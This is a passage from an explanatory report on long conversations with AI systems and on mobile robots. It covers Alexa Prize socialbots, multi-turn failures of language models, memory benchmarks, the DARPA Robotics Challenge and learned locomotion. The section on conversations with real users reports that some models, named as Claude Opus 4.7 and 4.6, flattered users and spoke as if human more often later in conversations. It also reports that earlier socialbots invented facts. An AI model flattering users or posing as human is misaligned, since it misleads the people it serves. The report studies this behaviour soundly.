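No team ever won the grand prize. In 2023, the grant was still on offer to the first team to meet the conditions, and Amazon stated that none did. Both winners in the table fell well short of a 4.0 rating from the judges. They won four years apart, and although Alquist's conversations were more than a third longer, its rating was only 0.11 higher.

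The durations in the table look inconsistent because the rows use different statistics. Chirpy Cardinal's median conversation lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds, so half of its conversations had ended by then. Its 90th percentile was 12 minutes 55 seconds, so one conversation in ten lasted longer than that. A reader who saw only the median might think that people tried the socialbot briefly and left, while a reader who saw only the 90th percentile might think it was well on the way to 20 minutes.

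Hu and colleagues explain that Amazon used the 90th percentile as its main measure because it approximates the longest conversation a socialbot can sustain with a dedicated partner. That choice is reasonable if many users are just curious or started the program by accident. A 2023 team from Carnegie Mellon University found some evidence that many users are like this. People who asked for the socialbot by name were much less likely to leave early than people who used a general phrase containing a word like "chat".

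Still, the 90th-percentile conversation length can make the goal seem closer than it was. The best figure in 2020 was 14 minutes 19 seconds, so at most a tenth of any socialbot's conversations lasted that long, and fewer reached 20 minutes. The grand prize required two-thirds of conversations in the final to reach 20 minutes. The final used judges and a willing partner rather than users at home, but under the same rule, the 33rd percentile for home users would have had to reach 20 minutes.

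### Why language models did not raise the scores

All nine teams in 2023 used large language models, and the results were no better than before. The best rating was slightly lower than in 2021, and the 90th-percentile duration was about a quarter shorter. Johnston and colleagues are inconsistent about this comparison. Their weekly charts of the finalists show the best ratings and durations overtaking those of 2021 around the time of the final, but they conclude that ratings were lower "across the board". Either way, the models did not bring the large improvement one might have expected.

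One explanation is that users had come to expect more, because many people had seen what a good chatbot could do after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some evidence for rising expectations comes from the previous round, when Amazon let some users talk to the 2020 winner again and its rating was 9.7% lower than a year earlier. Hu and colleagues point out that its knowledge was out of date by then, which may account for part of the drop. The retest also took place before ChatGPT appeared, so it supports the general idea but does not measure ChatGPT's effect.

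Speed was another problem. A few seconds of silence are tolerable in a text chat but awkward in speech, and Johnston and colleagues describe delay as a critical factor in users' ratings. Some socialbots gave a short initial response while a larger model worked on the rest. While the user was listening and thinking, Chirpy Cardinal's 2023 version predicted several things they might say and had a large model prepare an answer to each. If the user said something else, a smaller and faster model answered instead.

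Many teams chose small models for speed and cost. GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won first place using mainly Vicuna 13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts in training). GPT-3, released three years earlier, had 175 billion. The 2023 results are therefore poor evidence of what the strongest models of the time could have done with an instant connection to Alexa.

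The models also waited for the user to provide direction, because their developers had trained them to follow instructions. This suited question-answering better than small talk, where the conversation stalled if the user ran out of things to say. GauchoChat's developers wrote 20 instructions for the model, such as to share a thought-provoking quote and ask what the user made of it, and trained a second program to choose among them. They also had the socialbot change the subject when the user seemed bored. Ratings rose by about 0.5 after the first change and by 0.3 to 0.4 after the second, though the socialbot was in constant development, so other changes may have contributed.

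The teams' priorities had also shifted. The 2023 final took place on devices with screens, and finalists spent much of their time on pictures, videos and animated characters. New teams' starting ratings were about 0.3 lower than in 2021, which Johnston and colleagues attribute to the effort of integrating language models.

Finally, the older socialbots were strong competition because people had written much of their content by hand. In Chirpy Cardinal's 2020 data, modules with more scripted content were generally more strongly associated with higher ratings. In 2018, the Alana team found that removing a rule-based module modelled on ELIZA hurt its ratings more than removing any other. Scripts work well on the topics their writers have foreseen, and socialbots tended to steer users towards those topics.

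In this respect, the 2023 round was a bigger advance than it appears from the ratings. For the first time, socialbots with little or no hand-written dialogue could compete with the others, and they could discuss a broader range of topics. A much more general method earned roughly equal ratings, which is progress on open-ended conversation even if users did not enjoy it more.

### Ability or interest?

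A long conversation requires some ability, since few people will keep talking to a program that never makes sense. But its length also depends on the user's interest, how much time they have and what the socialbot offers. A socialbot can use a quiz to keep someone occupied for 20 minutes without understanding anything they say. Some teams in 2017 added games and quizzes, which produced longer conversations and higher ratings. Amazon told the teams to remove these features, and the following year it banned games and quizzes.

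Screens may have had a similar effect in 2023. Among conversations on devices with a screen, the best 90th-percentile duration was 14 minutes 27 seconds, 58% above the overall figure. The best rating was 3.54, compared with 3.50 overall. People who own such devices may differ from other users, but the socialbots are unlikely to have been much better at conversation just because a display was present.

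The link between duration and satisfaction also weakens in long conversations. An earlier analysis of socialbots found that longer conversations received higher ratings, but Paranjape and colleagues found that Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. They suggest that the socialbot ran out of new material. A user who stays for a long time may therefore leave less satisfied than one who stops while the chat is still fun.

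Requiring a high rating as well as a long conversation helps, but ratings also depend on the user. Hu and colleagues asked outside annotators to rate 930 conversations that users had already rated. The users gave an average of 3.37 and the annotators 2.84, with a correlation of only about 0.2. A third of the users gave five stars, compared with 3% of the annotators. In another study, they found that more agreeable people gave higher ratings. Neither set of ratings is simply the correct one, because an outsider can judge whether the replies made sense but not whether the user enjoyed the conversation.

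The final with judges avoided some of these problems. Its participants were there to talk, so they would not leave for unrelated reasons, and the judges could stop a conversation that had become incoherent. This made the grand prize a better test of sustained coherence than the user data. But the final did not measure whether an ordinary person would choose to continue, so it was a less direct test of whether people enjoyed talking to a socialbot.

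The unclaimed prize bears on the argument that general AI is far off because five rounds of well-supported work did not produce a socialbot that could reliably hold a good spoken conversation for 20 minutes. It is weaker evidence of why they fell short, since misheard words, slow replies and bored users lowered the results along with failures to understand. According to Johnston and colleagues, socialbots in 2023 still invented facts, contradicted themselves and changed the subject before the user was ready. They also had limited ability to adapt to the same person over several conversations, which a single 20-minute chat would not have tested.

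## Long conversations with large language models

Chirpy Cardinal needed separate programs to identify the topic, classify the user's remark, keep track of the subject and choose among candidate replies. A large language model does all of this with one network. Earlier language models such as GPT-2 could not handle a conversation of several turns, so developers used them as components of specialised systems (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*). Since ChatGPT, the language model has usually handled the whole conversation.

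### The context window

The model itself keeps no record of a conversation between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the chat software gives it the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the user mentions *The Matrix* and ten minutes later asks who directed it, the title is still in the text. The model has learned in training how to connect a word like "it" to an earlier mention, so it doesn't need a special component to do this.

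This removes the problem of one hand-built stage passing its mistakes to the next. But a mistake in a reply stays in the text from which the model generates all its later replies.

The context window is the limited amount of text that a large language model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. An hour of ordinary speech is roughly 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, and many current models accept well over 100,000 tokens. An hour-long chat therefore fits easily, but a year of daily chats does not.

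When a conversation no longer fits in the window, the software has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which loses any detail that seemed unimportant when the summary was written. It can also use retrieval, which means keeping old messages in a database, searching them whenever the user says something new and copying the most relevant passages into the window. Many assistants also store short notes about the user, such as "vegetarian", and add them to later conversations.

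With each of these methods, the model can use only what the software selects. If a user asks for a restaurant recommendation, a search for earlier messages about restaurants may miss a nut allergy the user mentioned last month.

Text inside the window can cause problems too. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites through conversation, the text can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length relatively well, but the pass rates of Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 dropped sharply in later turns. When the researchers reduced Claude's token limit from 30,000 to 10,000, its score rose from 42.0 to 47.8. Claude scored 76.1 in a single turn, so length was probably only a small part of the problem.

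### One message or several

Laban and colleagues tested whether models do worse when the same information arrives over several messages instead of one. People often use models this way. In an earlier experiment cited in their paper, people who had a full instruction to pass on through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information. One instruction says that Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to have 60. It became five shards:

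1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

With all of this in one message, the model can work out that eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. When the shards arrive one at a time, the model has a rate and a target after the fourth and may answer 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth shard makes that answer wrong, and the model should start again. If it instead keeps the three hours and adds the time Jay needs to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in them, it gets 3 + 24 ÷ 20 = 4.2 hours. This correction looks sensible but is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra time.

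Something similar happened in one of the published conversations, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a total number of calories. In its first reply, the model described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It later updated these assumptions alongside the facts the user had given. Its final answer counted only the calories in the mini blueberry muffins, instead of giving the correct total of 85,000.

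Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn and reworded it to fit the conversation. The six tasks were writing Python code, querying a database, calling software functions, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables and summarising documents. On the first four, the conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had no shards left, so a model could give several wrong answers and still succeed. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

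As a control, the researchers gave the models all the shards as a bulleted list in one message. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, show the pattern.

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
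| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores with the bulleted list were 95% of those with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. When the models received one shard per turn, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their performance. The two reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, lost about as much as the others.

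In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. But neither model did worse at translation when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, because each new pair of sentences didn't change the earlier translation. The problem seems to arise when a later message changes what the whole answer should be.

### Ability and reliability

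A lower average can reflect a loss of ability or a loss of reliability. Suppose a model scores 90% with full instructions and 60% with shards. If it now solves six tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other four, it has lost ability. If it can still solve nine of the ten, but each only about two-thirds of the time, it has lost reliability.

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to separate aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, from unreliability, the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When they revealed the instructions piece by piece, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A good run and a bad run of the same instruction were then about 50 points apart.

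The paper's conclusion that models mainly lose reliability is fair, but its definition of aptitude is generous. On a task with a right or wrong answer, two successes in ten runs are enough for a 90th percentile of 100. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that a model can still sometimes find the answer, which is little help to a user who has only one conversation.

Early answers seem to be part of the cause. On the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of a conversation's turns, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early could try again as more information arrived, so their first attempts probably made their later answers worse, although the two groups of conversations may also have contained different problems.

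Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the information in shards, 76.6 when the user also restated everything in a final message, and 90.9 when the same list was the first and only message. The final restatement contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must account for much of the remaining 14-point gap. Making the models' word choices less random did not solve the problem either.

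Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that performance drops in these conversations because the model misunderstands what the user wants at each stage, not because it lacks the necessary ability. They also argue that aligning the model's understanding more closely with the user's intent substantially reduces the drop.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers trained five small models in two steps. They first gave each model example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details instead of guessing. They then ran the model on the same problem in both formats and adjusted it so that its predictions after the last shard resembled those it made with the full list. No stronger model supplied the answers. On maths problems, the training closed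 75–100% of the gap between the two formats.

This suggests that the models already had the skill but used it badly in conversation. Conventional training may encourage this by rewarding replies that look helpful immediately. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence is from maths. The evidence doesn't show that the same training would work when the user has no clear goal or changes their mind.

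### Newer models

The drop has persisted in newer models, though it seems to be smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects that real users would cause larger drops, because the test's simulated user never changes its mind.

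*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same six tasks. In about a third of 2,989 paired comparisons, a model did clearly worse when it received the instruction in shards than when it received it in full. The size of the drop depended on both the task and the model. A high score with the full instruction did not reliably predict a small drop.

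The team also tested whether the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. After a conversation ended, they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by about 3 points overall. In a smaller sample, repeating the word to match the length of each original reply gave almost the same result as using it once, so the benefit did not come from shortening the text.

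The small average gain of three points may hide larger effects in both directions, because removing all the replies also removes useful ones. The team therefore replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates how easy the problem would be to fix, because the team tried about six replacements per conversation and only one had to work.

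Results from other kinds of conversation are more mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and every other model's score fell too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Unlike Laban's comparison, these two do not hold the task constant, so the follow-ups may simply be harder. *ToolTurns* also warns that its automated judge had no access to evidence from earlier in the dialogue.

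Some newer models are much steadier. *MIRAGE* (2026) varies the state of a conversation and tests whether a model can still use earlier evidence. GPT-5 succeeded on 76 of 100 items in every state. Reasoning may also help more than it did in 2025. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that turning on reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points, though it helped least with keeping models from acting too early.

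### Memory across sessions

LongMemEval is a widely used test of whether an assistant can remember earlier chats, much as a friend remembers last month's conversation without rereading it. *Hippocampus* (2026) describes it as 500 questions, each about a history of several chats between a user and an assistant. The system goes through the chats in order and answers the question after the last one.

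The questions test five abilities. The simplest is finding a fact the user mentioned once. The second is combining facts from several chats, and the third is working out when things happened. The fourth is using newer information when it replaces older information. If a user says in March that they live in Leeds and in June that they have moved to York, the right answer in July is York. The fifth is responding that the history doesn't contain the answer, instead of guessing, when that is the case. A second language model usually marks each answer as right or wrong.

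Each history in the standard version of LongMemEval contains around 115,000 tokens, according to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026). That is about as much text as a long novel, but it fits in the context window of many current models. A system can therefore do well by rereading the whole history, so the benchmark tests searching a long text more than lasting memory. *Memanto* (2026) argues that as context windows grow, scores on such benchmarks depend increasingly on the underlying model's reasoning rather than on the design of its memory. Longer versions of LongMemEval, with more than a million tokens, are a better test of memory.

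LoCoMo, the other common benchmark, has the same weakness more severely. Its conversations run for about 600 turns over up to 32 sessions but average only about 16,000 tokens. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) adds that simple questions dominate LoCoMo, so a high overall score can hide poor reasoning about time or about several facts at once. It also warns that the model used to grade LongMemEval may be biased.

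These problems make a single score a poor measure of how close machines are to human memory, but *Memory Type Varies* (2026) still describes a substantial gap between leading systems and people in remembering and reasoning over long interactions. Retrieval alone doesn't remove the difficulty of using information that arrives in pieces. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method improved the answers, but on average each still did worse when the question was spread over several turns than when it was given in full.

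The benchmarks also leave out much of what people use memory for. A question such as "Where do I live?" makes it clear that something needs to be looked up, but people often use what they remember without being asked. For example, a friend who knows about a recent bereavement avoids certain jokes. A system that searches only for passages similar to the latest message could easily miss that connection.

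### Conversations with real users

Simulated users cooperate and have a definite task, whereas real users may just want company. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gets closer to ordinary use by testing 16 models on real conversations. For every user message, the model receives the conversation up to that point and writes a reply, which Claude Opus 4.6 checks for undesirable behaviour such as flattery or deliberately speaking as if the model were human.

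Grok 4.7 did best but still failed 20.1% of the checks. GPT-6 Astra came second, failing 24.0%. Grok failed at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages in a separate test. The difference is not clear evidence that Grok's behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on, because a check that covers several replies gives the model more chances to fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 stood out. They ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on continued conversations, mainly because they flattered users and used human-like speech far more often in the continued conversations. Their rankings on opening messages were therefore a poor guide to their behavior in longer conversations.

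The method probably misses some kinds of drift, because each model continued an existing conversation and its own earlier flattery could not influence the user's next message. In a real friendship with a chatbot, a slightly too agreeable reply might encourage the user to seek more agreement, and the effect could grow over weeks.

Evidence also suggests that models do too little to find out what users mean. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. This fits the finding that models often answer before they have the information they need.

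### What remains of the conversational gap

GPT-4.5's Turing test result shows that fluency is no longer the obstacle in typed conversation. The range of topics is no longer an obstacle either, since these experiments used general-purpose models for school maths, database queries and medical questions, without a hand-written module for each subject.

The gap in coherence over an hour-long conversation has largely closed too, at least for ordinary chat. An hour's conversation uses about a tenth of the text that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled relatively well in *FronTalk*. The Alexa Prize's goal of a twenty-minute conversation would probably be much easier to meet today, especially in text. Coherence here means staying on the subject and using what the other person has said. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a problem that keeps changing, and Li and colleagues still found clear drops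 in performance on such problems.

Lasting memory remains a gap, and learning from conversation may be a deeper one. A conversation does not normally change the network's parameters. If a user teaches a model a new card game, it can follow the rules while they are in its context window, and stored notes can bring them back the next day. But notes can only partly replace practice. A person who plays every week gets better at the game and at reading a particular opponent, but can't write down everything they have learned. The small models that Chen and colleagues studied learned to wait for missing details only because the researchers trained them separately on prepared examples. One of Rodney Brooks's forecasts is also about long-term context.

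Speech adds the problem of turn-taking. A typed message ends when the user presses a key, but a speaker may pause mid-sentence to think, so a system that replies too soon interrupts and one that waits for a long silence seems slow. The system also has to decide whether "mm-hm" means "go on" or "let me speak". Written transcripts lack most of the timing that people use to make these decisions.

Developers now sell models that take in speech and produce speech directly. In a July 2026 roundup, the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) listed better handling of interruptions among the advances in live conversation brought by systems such as GPT-Live-1. In September, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Google had released two similar models under the name Gemini 3.8 Live. Better handling of interruptions is not the same as human turn-taking, though, and the spoken Turing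 test described earlier cannot show how close these systems come to it, because the test used older systems and its researchers evened out the pauses between speakers.

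## Mobile robots from the Stanford Cart to the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Hans Moravec spent much of the 1970s trying to get a robot, the Stanford Cart, across a room before he wrote his 1988 remark about the skills of a one-year-old. The Cart was a television camera on a wheeled platform about a metre square. A radio link connected it to a mainframe computer, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. For his doctorate, Moravec wrote a program that drove the Cart around obstacles using only the camera's images.

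### How the Cart found its way

At each stop, the camera slid along a 52 cm track and took nine pictures at intervals of 6.5 cm. The program picked about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, such as the corners of a chair, and searched for the same patches in the other eight. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways. If the camera moves a distance *b* and a patch shifts by *d* in the picture, its distance is

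*Z* = *fb* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length of the camera. A patch that shifts half as far is therefore twice as far away.

The program sometimes matched the wrong patches, so it made a separate estimate of the distance from each of the 36 possible pairs of its nine pictures. Correct matches gave similar distances while wrong ones scattered, so the program chose the distance where the estimates clustered. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough (Moravec, 1983, *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*).

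The program then planned a route around all the patches, drove the Cart a little under a metre and started again. It also had to compare the patches' positions before and after each move to work out how far the Cart had really gone. Even under good conditions, the Cart followed its commands only to within about 20%.

The Stanford Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel one metre. Taking the pictures, matching image patches and planning the route each took about a third of that time. A 20-metre course took about five hours, so the Cart would have needed about an hour to cross a five-metre living room.

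The Cart did fairly well indoors. On one course, Moravec expected it to go around the ends of two rows of obstacles, but it tried a shortcut through a gap barely wide enough, until a fading battery and a busy computer forced him to end the run. It always detected a chair placed in front of it, but it missed cardboard trees and rocks about half the time because their clean white surfaces had no distinctive patches to track.

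The outdoor run went worse. The program was so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and it tended to track the edges of shadows because of their high contrast. It also miscalculated the Cart's movements, so it recorded the same obstacles in two different places and mapped a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to erase the faulty map, and the Cart then drove straight into a cardboard rock.

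These failures fit Moravec's later remark. The program solved the tidy mathematical problem of finding the shortest route around a set of circles well enough to surprise Moravec, but it was much worse at detecting a white object in front of the Cart. However, when he made a modest change to the program and reran it on the outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared. At least some of the difficulty came from a correctable mistake and a slow computer, so the Cart's performance was not a good measure of how hard vision is in principle.

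### The 2015 finals

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the DARPA Robotics Challenge between 2012 and 2015 to encourage people to develop robots for disaster sites. Before the first trials with real robots, in December 2013, programme manager Gill Pratt hoped the robots would do about as well as a one-year-old child.

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. A robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut into a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point. DARPA announced that teams would have about an hour for the whole course, compared with four hours in the trials. Each team had one run per day, and the better run counted. Ackerman reports in *DARPA Announces Tasks for DRC Finals* that one team asked to attach a safety rope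 in exchange for a penalty, but DARPA refused.

DARPA also deliberately limited communication between the robots and their operators, who could not see the course directly. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* compares the connection at its slowest to a 1990s dial-up modem and describes faster periods that allowed more direct control. The permanent link ran at 9,600 baud, or roughly 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to arrive, so operators could not steer by live video when they had only this link.

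The winner received $2 million, second place $1 million and third place $500,000.

| Team | Points out of 8 | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST (South Korea) | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC (United States) | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue (United States) | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue (Germany) | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian (United States) | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT (United States) | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU (United States) | 7 | 56:06 |

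Eleven of the 23 teams in the final ranking scored three points or fewer.

### How much the robots did themselves

Pratt told MIT Technology Review (2015) that the robots were "incredibly dumb" and "mostly just puppets". The teams described a more even division of labour between robot and operator. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected voluntary reports from many of the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found that no robot worked entirely by teleoperation (control by a person at a distance) and that none was fully autonomous even within a single task.

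To turn a valve, for example, an operator typically marked it in a camera image or laser scan. In many teams, software then worked out the valve's exact position and size, and the robot carried out a stored plan. Software also kept the robot balanced and planned its footsteps, which the operator could correct. If all went well, the operator did little more than locate objects.

But most teams had stored just one plan for each task, because they knew the type of valve, the door handle and the vehicle model in advance. No robot could accept an instruction such as "turn valve 204", find the valve on a map and choose a suitable way to turn it.

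Most of the flexibility came from people. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) had one person controlling the robot, a co-pilot reading from a checklist and two others planning the run. Nine people controlled NimbRo's robot during different tasks, according to The Robot Report. Operators had practised for months, so completing the course reflected the team's abilities as much as the robot's.

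### Why robots fell or got stuck

Operators made many of the most serious mistakes. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people physically rescued the robot. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot moved fast enough to lose its balance, but time pressure did cause problems for the operators.

Small perception errors could make a robot fall. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the level of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rubble. Small differences could also disrupt grasping and cutting. Even the robot from KAIST, which won the contest, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one the team had practised with.

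Robots on wheels and tracks also had trouble balancing, which surprised the teams. Two of these robots fell and two more nearly did. None of the robots steadied itself with a stair railing, a wall or a door frame, as most people would. Holding a railing makes climbing physically easier but makes the calculations harder, because the control software has to account for every point of contact, and its commands can jump abruptly when a hand or foot touches something new.

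Hardware failed often as well. Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The WPI-CMU team's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between breakdowns, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU also had software bugs that extensive testing on copies of the course had not revealed.

These categories help show what engineers should work on, but most accidents don't fit neatly into one. IHMC's first day is a good example.

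### One fall and its causes

IHMC's Atlas had to step forward and down from flat cinder blocks onto tilted ones. When its rear ankle could bend no further, the robot's weight moved to the front edge of that foot and the software could no longer control its balance.

The team knew about this problem, and their solution was to make the robot stand taller and lean forward before a large step. Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) explains that the operators did not realise this step needed the adjustment. The ankle reached its limit, and the robot fell backwards.

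After a reset, the robot crossed the blocks but fell again on the first stair. The team was short of time and rushing, the stair-climbing program had a bug, and the robot's body was swaying, probably because of damage from the first fall. Overnight the team fixed the bug, changed its approach to the stairs and decided to go more slowly. The next day the robot completed all eight tasks, then fell during a victory walk.

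The team's summary attributes one of the first day's falls to operator error and the other to a software mistake. That is reasonable shorthand, but either a more flexible ankle or a program that checked whether a planned step was too large would have prevented the fall attributed to operator error. Without such a check, the robot depended on a person to remember how large a step it could take.

The results also show how errors compound. IHMC succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task in practice. If the rate were exactly 80% and the tasks were independent, the robot would complete all eight only 17% of the time. At 90% per task, the figure would be 43%.

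### Stopping before a fall

WPI-CMU used the same model of robot but a different strategy. It was the only team that attempted every task on both days without a fall or a reset, and it scored 14 of 16 possible points. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, credit slow movement and software that could predict a fall.

The prediction used the capture point, roughly the place on the ground where a moving robot must support itself to come to rest. If the robot's centre of mass is at horizontal position *x* and height *h* and moves at speed *v*, the corrected capture point is

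*x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*) + Δ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ accounts for outside forces and errors in the robot's model of its own weight. With the centre of mass one metre high and moving at 0.2 metres per second, the second term is about 6 cm. If the result came too close to the edge of the area under the feet, the software stopped the current movement while continuing to balance.

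During the rehearsal, the robot was stepping sideways through a door when the cage protecting its head caught on the frame. The software detected the unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground until the operators could free it. On the second day of the finals, a forearm failed during the cutting task, and the drill wedged in the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, which again stayed upright.

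In both cases, the software detected a problem, but people had to work out what to do next. Detecting the problem was still valuable, because stopping early only delayed the robot, which would otherwise probably have fallen. It would help less in a home with no operator.

### Learning to walk in simulation

In the year after the finals, IHMC programmed its robot to test each foothold by shifting its weight and to swing its upper body to keep its balance on narrow surfaces. Both changes improved the same general method, in which engineers write down the physics of the robot and software calculates the forces needed for the next movement. The method works well as long as the physical model is accurate, but Atkeson and colleagues list many sources of error in theirs, including friction, communication delays, bending parts and the effects of heat on the motors.

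Reinforcement learning takes a different approach. A neural network receives measurements such as joint angles, the tilt of the body and the desired walking speed, and outputs a target for each joint many times a second. A computer simulates the robot and gives it a numerical reward *r* at each step, for example for moving at the right speed, minus penalties for wasted energy or a fall. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total

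*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count a little more. At first the simulated robot simply collapses. Movements that keep it up for longer earn more reward, and the network gradually produces more of them.

A fall in simulation damages nothing, and a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. Running at normal speed, 4,000 of them collect over five months of experience every hour. The WPI-CMU team, by contrast, skipped most tasks in the rehearsal because it feared that a single fall without a rope would wreck its Atlas robot.

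A network trained on only one simulated body may fail on a real one. Researchers therefore vary the friction, the weight of each part, the strength of the motors and the delays from one simulated robot to the next. The network must learn a way of walking that works across the whole range, which researchers hope includes the real robot. This deals with many of the modelling errors on Atkeson and colleagues' list without requiring exact measurements of them.

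Robots learn to recover from pushes by the same method. Researchers shove the simulated robots at random, and only those that regain their balance continue to collect rewards. To teach a dance, they record a person's movements and reward the robot for matching them closely. For stairs and rough ground, they start with easy terrain and make it harder as the network improves. By the early 2020s, four-legged robots trained in simulation could cross mud, rubble and stairs outdoors, and the same techniques have since improved humanoids.

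This is substantial progress on one of the skills Moravec had in mind. Simulation can substitute for some of the evolutionary experience he considered important, at least where a computer can reproduce the relevant physics. Rigid feet on firm ground are relatively easy to simulate.

Doors are harder because the robot has to recognise the handle, find out whether the door opens towards it and adjust to the strength of the spring. To pull a door open, it must also step back while holding the handle. The door in the 2015 finals opened with a push, and the teams knew the handle in advance, so even a perfect score did not show that a robot could open unfamiliar doors.

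Figure reported a 56% success rate for household chores, which is some evidence of how well its robots cope with clutter. But chores combine walking with handling objects, so the rate does not show how often balance or navigation caused failures, and it does not measure performance on stairs or doors.

### What acrobatics prove

In November 2017, two years after Atlas robots toppled in Pomona, Boston Dynamics released a video of a newer version doing a backflip. Its engineers had designed the movement using a physical model of the robot. Learned controllers later made similar feats much more common, but people still disagree about how much these feats prove.

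On one view, robot flips show real progress in balance. To land a flip, a robot has to control its rotation and absorb the impact without breaking its motors or joints. No operator could correct it in mid-air over a slow radio link. No two landings are identical, so a robot that only replayed recorded joint movements would soon fall over. It has to correct small errors within a fraction of a second, which many robots could not do in 2015.

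Sceptics reply that the robot is performing a rehearsed routine on a floor its engineers know. It doesn't have to decide what to do or move anything out of its way. The team may also leave failures out of the video. If a routine works only one time in five, filming ten attempts gives the team an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

Atkeson and colleagues made a similar complaint about their own field in 2015. Researchers had produced many videos of convincing robots, but most of the robots did badly in a test the researchers did not control. They also argued that roboticists had focused too much on recovering from pushes, when robots more often fell because of their own mistakes. A robot might, for example, pull itself over while opening a heavy door.

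The sceptics are right about the limits of video evidence, but they sometimes underestimate the skill involved. Balance learned for a dance is also useful on a wet kitchen floor. Whether it is enough depends on how the robot copes with changes its developers did not choose, such as a loose rug or a box on the stairs. A convincing test would let outsiders pick the building and would count every attempt. The robots in Brooks's forecast would need this kind of reliability to find their way around an ordinary home.

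Success at balancing is easy to define, which is an advantage for machine learning. A computer can detect a fall instantly and reduce the reward. It is much harder to simulate a crumpled towel or to calculate how close it is to being folded.

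## Folding laundry from 2010 to 2026

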